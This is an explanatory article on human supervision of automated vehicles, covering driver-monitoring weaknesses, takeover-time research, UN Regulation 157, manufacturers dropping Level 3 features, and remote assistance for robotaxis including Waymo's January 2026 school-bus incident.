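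The operator had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show, although she told investigators she had been attending to the system's tablet. During her last glance down, which lasted about 5 seconds, the car travelled roughly 100 metres.

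The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had not adequately recognised that risk or guarded against it.

Less than five months earlier, Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. But Uber did not replace all of the Volvo system's functions.

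Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would perform, but it also assumed that the driver did nothing.

Relying on the operator was the weakest part of the design, but Uber rarely used its camera recordings to check the operator's habits. An alarm set to sound after 3 seconds of looking down would have gone off seven times in those last three minutes.

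### Driver monitoring

Many newer cars monitor the driver automatically. Sensors in the steering wheel detect either touch or the small forces that hands apply. They can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road, and a driver can sometimes fool a force sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. A camera facing the driver can estimate the direction of the head and eyes, which makes it better suited to systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

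When the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message on the dashboard, then escalates to a sound or vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may slow down and stop. Some systems also lock the driver out of the assistance for a period or for the rest of the trip, which gives drivers a reason to stay attentive.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if the driver is not. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no equivalent federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

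The rule for resetting the warning timer matters as much as the camera. Suppose a car warns its driver after 5 seconds of looking away, and any glance at the road resets the timer. A driver who alternates between 4 seconds looking at a screen and half a second looking at the road will never get a warning, despite looking away 89% of the time. If the car instead allowed a total of 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, the same driver would get a warning after 11 seconds. These numbers are invented, but investigators found this kind of weakness in a car already on the market.

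### Hands-free driving after 2024

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that killed three people. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which offers hands-free partial automation called BlueCruise. On the night of February 24, 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E going almost 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in a highway lane. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Investigators found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the car before impact.

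In both cases, the driver of a car ahead had just swerved around the obstacle, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. People driving for themselves could at least see the danger and react.

A brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer in Ford's camera system, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking back at the infotainment screen. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so the Philadelphia driver could have held up a phone and used it without getting an alert.

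Complacency was not the only cause. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and the Honda driver in San Antonio was impaired by alcohol. Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the equipment worked as Ford had designed it and the design allowed drivers to stop monitoring. The design also let them switch off automatic emergency braking, as Shepardson noted for Reuters.

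Broader research suggests that these drivers' behaviour was not unusual. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as texting, but their mental workload did not differ significantly from that in manual driving. This counts against the simple explanation that drivers turn to their phones because supervising the automation takes less mental effort than driving, although individual studies disagree and workload is hard to measure.

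The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who take up other tasks while using automation are less aware of the situation than in manual driving.

US regulation has lagged behind. The NTSB says the country urgently needs performance requirements for driver monitoring, and notes that two crash-testing organisations, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), already use stricter tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is still researching how well driver monitoring prevents distraction. Its defects office opened its own investigation of the BlueCruise crashes, according to WardsAuto. NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", Shepardson reported.

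Stricter tests should push manufacturers toward better cameras and timers. The tests' effect on crashes is harder to establish, partly because the NTSB considers NHTSA's crash data on partial automation incomplete. No federal rule requires partial automation systems to record their operation.

### What helps

Among the remedies aimed at the person, attention checks have the most direct support. Long and repeated glances away preceded the crashes in Tempe and San Antonio, and a camera can detect such glances. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring attentiveness in real time. The NTSB judged these changes a start on fixing Uber's lack of supervision. But the evidence comes mainly from accident investigations, which show that poor monitoring can contribute to a crash but not how many crashes good monitoring prevents.

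Checking a person's eyes also can't establish that they understand what is in front of them. Bainbridge made the same point about requiring plant operators to log instrument readings, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A button that a yard monitor has to press every few minutes would also have this weakness.

Changing the mix of tasks has some experimental support. In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected failures well when monitoring was their only task, which argues against giving a safety monitor paperwork to relieve boredom. Variable reliability also kept people alert, but yards should not make their trucks less reliable to achieve this. It would be better to rotate people between monitoring and active work, with each monitoring spell well under half an hour. The experiments make this approach plausible but did not test it.

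Manual practice helps operators with diagnosis and action, the last two steps of monitoring. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Trainers can't simulate unknown faults, so in her view training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A fallback operator who practises every week may handle a truck skilfully in an emergency but still fail to notice when one starts, because practice doesn't make a person look at the screen at the right time.

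Inserted test events are meant to help with that earlier step. The yard could add simulated faults to the monitor's display, without affecting the truck. The monitor would then see faults more often, and the yard could measure how many they catch. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Tests should therefore be clearly identifiable afterward, and the monitor must respond to each one as if it were real. Even then, a monitor who catches familiar test faults may miss an unfamiliar one.

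The strongest remedy for fast hazards is to stop relying on a person to detect them. Volvo's simulation suggests that the disabled emergency braking could have helped considerably in the Tempe crash, even with an entirely inattentive driver. Automatic braking is not a complete solution, since the conditions in both BlueCruise crashes probably exceeded what the Fords' collision avoidance systems could handle, though a recent federal standard addresses such conditions. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

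## Handing control from the machine back to a person

The driver of a Level 3 car does not have to monitor the road while the automation is on. They may answer messages or watch a film, and have to drive again only when the car signals them to take over. Loss of vigilance matters less than in supervised automation, because the driver does not have to spot problems unaided, but they may have no idea what is happening on the road when the signal comes.

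### From the request to a steady car

Imagine a car doing 130 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads something on a phone. A takeover then has seven steps:

1. The car detects a limit, such as roadworks where the lane markings end.
2. It issues a request through sound, vibration or a message on the dashboard.
3. The driver looks up.
4. The driver puts down the phone and moves hands and feet to the controls.
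5. The driver works out which lane is closing, who is alongside and how fast everyone is going.
6. The driver chooses a response and starts to brake or steer.
7. The driver steadies the car, until its speed and lane position are as good as in ordinary driving.

Researchers usually time only part of this process. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first intervention. Some experiments also record earlier moments, such as the first glance at the road or the first touch of the wheel. All these measurements end before step 7, and a driver can reach step 6 without having done step 5 properly.

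Drivers need much longer to drive well again than to take back the controls. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and more than 1.4 kilometres in 40.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without an emergency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. They put 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a secondary task. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres during the fastest takeover and about 800 during the slowest. Drivers with a secondary task took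 longer to respond, and their times varied more.

Nobody in that experiment was in danger, so the slowest driver may have been in no hurry. The longest times partly reflect how willing people are to stop what they are doing, which also matters on a real road.

The largest collection of results, the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all used simulators, and only five used a real car. The average takeover time in each condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Much of the difference is explained by the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown. Near the fast end of the range, people braking for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

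Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence about causes. The table shows the average change in mean takeover time.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
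| Sound instead of a visual request alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task (few studies) | +1.19 s |

What the driver is holding apparently affects takeovers more than what the driver is looking at. Designers should also be cautious about laboratory averages, because practice affects the results. People in an experiment expect something to happen, and many go through several takeovers in an hour. An owner who gets a first serious request after months of quiet motorway driving has neither that expectation nor that practice.

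Zhang and colleagues describe a review of 11 studies in which drivers with longer time budgets took longer to take over and drove better afterward. The reviewers thought that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds. Researchers who reviewed 17 studies judged 10 seconds adequate but warned that the driver's state and the traffic could change this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reviews takeover time, time budget and takeover performance together. This is the right way to study them, because a short takeover time may only mean that the driver grabbed the wheel in a hurry.

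### Why the average is a poor guide

Average takeover times conceal the drivers who are most at risk. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that their meta-analysis used means, so individual drivers could have been much slower, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that it measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so drivers are harder to predict in the situations that slow them down.

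An invented example shows how much the spread in takeover times matters. Suppose they average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the car allowed only the average time, about 38% of takeovers would come too late. With 7 seconds, about 4.5% would be late, and with 10 seconds, about 1.1%. In a fleet that issued 100,000 requests a day, about 1,100 takeovers a day would still miss the 10-second limit.

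A manufacturer can't choose who drives its vehicles, and the same driver may respond quickly in the morning and be half asleep at night. Giving drivers more time to take over reduces late takeovers but never eliminates them. A design that works for the slowest drivers therefore has to include a safe outcome for someone who doesn't respond at all.

### Air France 447

A quick takeover can also fail. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. About a second later, one of the two copilots said he had the controls. Four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people aboard.

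The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the intervening events in its 2012 final report. The copilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise it either.

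When the aircraft lost reliable speed data, its flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But when the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and the warning stopped. At times it came back when the copilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

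This was an excellent takeover time by the usual measure. The crew completed step 4 almost at once but never completed step 5, although they had more than four minutes. A car driver's task is easier in some ways, because the driver can see the road and can stop, but the driver has far less time and training than an airline pilot. The takeover request should therefore include the reason the automation is handing over control and what it can still do.

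### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

The rules for Level 3 driving on motorways are written on the assumption that some drivers will not respond when asked to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed without further input from the driver. Its first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic.

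The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. The system must issue one as soon as it detects an unexpected limit, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure that prevents it from meeting the requirements. It keeps driving during the demand and may slow down. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

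During the stop, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate takes v²/8 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. The table assumes the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Distance while stopping | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
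| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

If the handover began at 130 km/h, the car would have been standing still for more than 6 seconds by the time Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took the wheel.

When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. On the assumptions in the table, that means at least 524 metres ahead at 130 km/h. The car cannot always give that much notice. If its sensors first detect roadworks 200 metres away, it will reach them in 5.5 seconds at full speed. Its braking distance is 163 metres, so it can still stop in time if it starts braking within about a second.

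The driver therefore does not have to prevent a crash during the 10 seconds, because the regulation requires the system to manage all situations while it is active, including failures, and to avoid any collision it can safely avoid. If gentler braking is not enough, the system has to perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. It may delay switching off until the danger has passed, even if the driver intervenes.

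When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a demand to take over, the system may keep control until it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. It may then reduce its steering support gradually, so that the driver and the system briefly share control, as they do in some experimental cars.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs of availability such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a demand. If each interval runs to its limit, a car whose driver has passed out could travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts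 to stop. The system is still driving during that time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something else goes wrong.

When the takeover demand starts, the car must also shut off any film or game on its own displays. The rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, even though handheld devices slow takeovers considerably.

These timings appear to be stable, as the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022, with updates to 2025) mention no change to them in any supplement up to June 2025. But GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new UN regulation for automated driving, so manufacturers that choose this route would not have to follow Regulation 157's fixed timings. Countries have six months to object to the new regulation, according to a United Nations (2026) notice about the draft, which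 the Secretary-General received on July 28.

### Manufacturers withdraw the feature

Few drivers had the chance to use such a system, and by late 2026 the two German manufacturers that pioneered it had dropped it from their updated flagship cars.

Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that neither the updated S-Class nor EQS includes the system. The company cited lukewarm demand and high production costs, and its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that it had launched Drive Pilot too early. Mercedes plans a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has not set a date.

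Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that Drive Pilot had been the only Level 3 system available to drivers in the United States. It worked on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and the subscription cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

BMW sold Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to mid-2026. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* describes a feature that worked only in Germany, in slow traffic on approved motorway sections, at up to 60 km/h. It cost about €6,000. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW left it out of the updated 7 Series because too few customers wanted it, though development continues. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, expects increasingly capable Level 2 systems to dominate in the near term.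 He also singled out China for its rapid progress on Level 3.

Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it before launch, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report that relies on earlier coverage.

Cost and demand explain these decisions better than any known series of failed takeovers, though some of the cost comes from the handover. A car that has to keep driving for 10 seconds after a fault, and then stop safely, needs backup equipment. Drive Pilot has backup steering, brakes and power supply, and duplicates of some sensors. A Level 2 car can leave out much of that because its driver is supposed to be watching already.

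### Should this mode exist?

Critics want to skip Level 3 and build vehicles that never need the person inside to take over. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo already operate this way, with remote human help. Burzer also calls Level 4 Mercedes' next big step, but does not expect it in the company's private cars until after 2030. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* describes the "handover problem", in which the car must detect a hazard, alert the driver and drive safely for several more seconds in conditions it may not handle well. It quotes an expert who thinks the benefits don't justify the effort.

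The takeover research partly supports these critics. Response times vary widely, and a person who responds quickly may still misjudge the scene. A long warning does little to stop a driver from looking up, panicking and swerving after 2 seconds. The system's check for attentiveness may catch some of these cases, but it is much easier to detect whether drivers are paying attention than whether they understand the situation.

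Defenders of Level 3 can reply that under Regulation 157, if the driver fails to respond, the car comes to a controlled stop instead of crashing. They can also point out that Level 3 is being replaced by Level 2 systems such as BMW's motorway assistant, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they watch the road. Studies of partial automation suggest that some drivers will look away anyway, and they are not guaranteed a 10-second warning. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved a hands-free system of this kind. On this comparison, Level 3 looks more realistic, because its design allows for the driver's inattention.

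Responsibility during those 10 seconds is also disputed. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. It also wants the role of the "fallback user" to be clear and consistent across different sets of rules. Its position on responsibility fits Regulation 157, under which the system keeps driving until the takeover is complete.

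The defence works only as well as the automatic stop. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach in the circumstances, but a car that can't change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane. In a traffic jam at 60 km/h or less, the vehicles behind are already slow and close to stopping. But on a fast motorway at night, a stationary car in a live lane is the same kind of obstacle that the Ford hit in San Antonio.

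The case for Level 3 is fairly strong in slow traffic but much weaker at 130 km/h, unless the car can reliably reach the shoulder by itself, even after a fault. A car that can do this hardly needs its driver as a fallback and is close to Level 4 on the roads where it operates. This puts manufacturers in an awkward position, because the slow-traffic version is easier to defend on safety grounds but too few customers would pay for it.

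## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so it has to reach a safe state by itself. If its software can't work out how to continue from there, a person in an office helps, and may be a thousand miles away. Much of what the public knows about this help comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026: Aurora (which runs driverless trucks), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All of them had an interest in downplaying the person's role, so the letters are better evidence of what the companies designed than of how well it works.

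### One request from start to finish

A request for remote assistance usually begins when the driving software encounters something it can't resolve. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of an unusual road closure. Waymo writes in its own letter that its cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently proceed.

Different designs send different requests to the remote agent. A Waymo car may send a factual question. A Motional robotaxi typically stops first, then sends the scene and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. An agent who approves a plan can see what the vehicle will do next, but one who answers a factual question may not be thinking about how the vehicle will act on the answer.

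At Waymo, the request goes to any available agent certified for that type of question. The agent has not followed the trip and has to understand the scene from what the car sends. After answering, the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's time to look and reply. The car's software stays in control throughout and keeps working on the question. Waymo says the software settles the vast majority of requests before the agent has answered.

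When an answer arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors detect at that moment. It can then proceed, wait or reject the advice. Waymo describes a case in which an agent suggested a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's software can also adjust a suggestion before carrying it out.

Sometimes a vehicle gets no answer from remote assistance. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe in that case, for instance by pulling off the freeway. If an agent can't solve the problem remotely, Motional's vehicle stays where it is and the company may send staff to it.

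### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

A remote driver continuously corrects the steering and speed while watching video. The video arrives with a delay, and each correction takes effect after a further delay. Delay matters less in remote assistance, where a late answer mostly means that the vehicle waits longer.

Companies usually report one-way delay, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent. It does not include the time needed to assign the request, study the image and answer. The table gives the delays that Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected from the companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and the distance a car travels during each delay at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second).

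| Company and condition | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| Waymo, US centres, median | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad, median | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Motional, vehicle to agent | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, agent to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
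| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | – |

In remote driving, both the image sent to the driver and the command sent back would be delayed. If Waymo's median delays applied in each direction, a car at 30 mph would travel 4.0 metres with a US driver, or 6.7 metres with one abroad, before it could respond to anything its camera captured, even if the driver reacted instantly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance in research or federal standards.

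Many requests come from vehicles that are stopped or moving very slowly, but the scene around them can change while they wait. If an answer reaches the car 5 seconds after the camera took the image, a child walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 7 metres. A centre abroad adds 0.1 seconds in each direction, in which the child moves another 28 centimetres. The total delay therefore matters far more than the network's share of it, and most of it is human thinking time. Markey's office treats Waymo's slower overseas connection as a safety risk. The slower connection would be a serious objection to remote driving, but it is a weak one to advising a stopped car, provided the car checks the answer against live sensor data.

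A vehicle moving at 30 mph would travel 67 metres during the same 5 seconds, so a remote agent can only help with something farther away than that. Waymo accordingly says it does not design its requests for assistance for avoiding collisions in real time.

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to report that it lets staff drive its vehicles remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort after every other intervention has failed. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a vehicle would travel 2.2 metres during a total delay of half a second, but Tesla disclosed no delay figures, so outsiders cannot calculate the real distance.

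Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training.

Both companies have good reason to want such a tool because a car that waits safely can still be in the way. During a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to the scene, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo told Axios that the whole episode took less than three minutes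 (*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026), which is quick for recovering a stranded car but a long delay for an ambulance.

### How often people intervene

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their remote staff step in. Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies count such sessions differently, which would make comparisons misleading, and Waymo called its figures trade secrets. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its software has learned to get around obstacles, but these are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether its vehicles need less help overall.

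Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about its software, because the car resolves most of them itself. That is fair, but Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, and no company answered that either.

A safety engineer needs this second figure. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week. Suppose a person's answer changed the car's plan on one trip in 20, or 20,000 times a week. If agents were right 99.9% of the time, about 20 of those answers would be wrong each week. At 99% accuracy, about 200 would be. Both the frequency and the accuracy are hypothetical, and the real values could be much better or worse. Until companies publish them, outsiders can't tell whether a known mistake was rare or was a common one that happened to be recorded.

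Waymo evidently has some data on how its remote agents perform, because it rates them on correctness and handling time. It withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training. In 2025, the assessment firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme's training and daily operations, and whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving. Such an audit can establish that a company follows its procedures, but not how often its agents make mistakes.

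### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

The Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane, and stopped as Texas law requires. The NTSB reconstructed the order of events from video. After the car stopped, three others passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle then passed on the eastbound side, to the right of the waiting car, before the agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

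The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. Poor weather was not the reason. Four vehicles had already passed the bus, which may have made it look inactive to an agent who had only just seen the scene. The agent may also have misread the question or had a poor image. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. The agent's location in Novi makes both less likely, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines and Novi has the faster connection. A slow connection is also unlikely to explain why the agent missed stop arms that were out the whole time.

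Waymo's cars had already passed stopped school buses for a different reason. NHTSA (2025) describes a case in Atlanta in which a car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and down its left side while students were getting off. Waymo explains the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they moved on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17 and declared a recall in December.

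On the evidence so far, the January case was therefore a new kind of failure. The car had the corrected software and stayed where it was until input from a person led it to leave.

Regulators are still examining whether the correction was good enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on November 9, 2026, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March, names no probable cause. The agency's investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so a final report may not appear until 2027.

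### Which safeguards would have kept the car in place?

The companies' main safeguard is the machine veto, in which the vehicle refuses dangerous advice from an agent. This works well when the vehicle has its own evidence of the danger, such as when its sensors detect a cyclist about to enter the path an agent has suggested. In Austin, the car accepted the dangerous advice. The danger lay in the meaning of the bus's signals, which the car had asked about because it was unsure, and there may have been nothing physically blocking its lane for the sensors to detect.

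A veto could still have worked if the car had demanded more certainty before moving. Suppose its software put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

or about 1 in 12. A car that acts on whichever possibility is more likely would drive on. A car that moves past a possible school bus only when the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would stay. In its letter, Waymo gives no such threshold, only that the software can reject a suggestion when it "deems it appropriate".

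Better wording might also have helped. The prompt combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have meant that there was no school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have exposed a contradiction if the car had recognised a bus and the agent said there wasn't one. The agent should also be able to answer "can't tell". If the question had instead been whether the red lights had gone off and the stop arms had folded in, a hasty "No" would have kept the car in place. None of these changes would help an agent who looks at the bus and doesn't see the arms.

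A second agent could have caught that mistake. With the same invented numbers, a second, independent "No" would reduce the chance of active signals from about 1 in 12 to about 1 in 1,100. But the answers of two people looking at the same unclear picture are not independent. If half of all wrong answers came from images that fool everyone, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 23. The second agent would need a different camera view or a few more seconds of video, and should not see the first answer.

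The simplest safeguard would have been for the car to wait until its own sensors detected that the arms had folded in, whatever the agent said. It had already stopped in the right place, and every driver there had a legal duty to do the same. Of the four safeguards, this is the only one that would have worked regardless of why the agent was wrong, as long as the car treated a probable school bus as a school bus. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily for parked buses and other vehicles that look like school buses. Waiting can't be the rule everywhere, as the blocked ambulance showed, but a car can apply it to school buses because the reason to wait nearly always disappears by itself within minutes.

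Waymo could also have kept its cars away from school buses. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked it to stop operating while the buses were running, and Waymo refused. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests less drastic steps in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. He also estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that Waymo's cars break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Waymo told CBS News it was confident its cars do better than people around school buses, but did not give a rate.

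### Advice or control

Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote agents do not continuously watch any car, and that the software can use or reject their advice. Aurora relies on an industry guideline under which remote assistance cannot include safety-critical functions such as driving. On this view, the software remains responsible for safety because it alone carries out every movement.

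Critics reply that advice is safety-critical if it changes what the vehicle does. Markey's office argues that the Austin case shows how much power remote staff have over vehicles they never steer. The software made the final decision in that case, but it relied on the agent's answer. If the agent had replied "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed behind the stop arms.

Waymo's distinction still matters in practice because a wrong answer from a remote agent is less dangerous than a bad steering command. The agent can't steer the car into a person, and the car's collision avoidance keeps working while it follows the advice. In its recall report, Waymo made this point about the earlier bus incidents, none of which led to a collision. The same protection was presumably active on East Oltorf Street.

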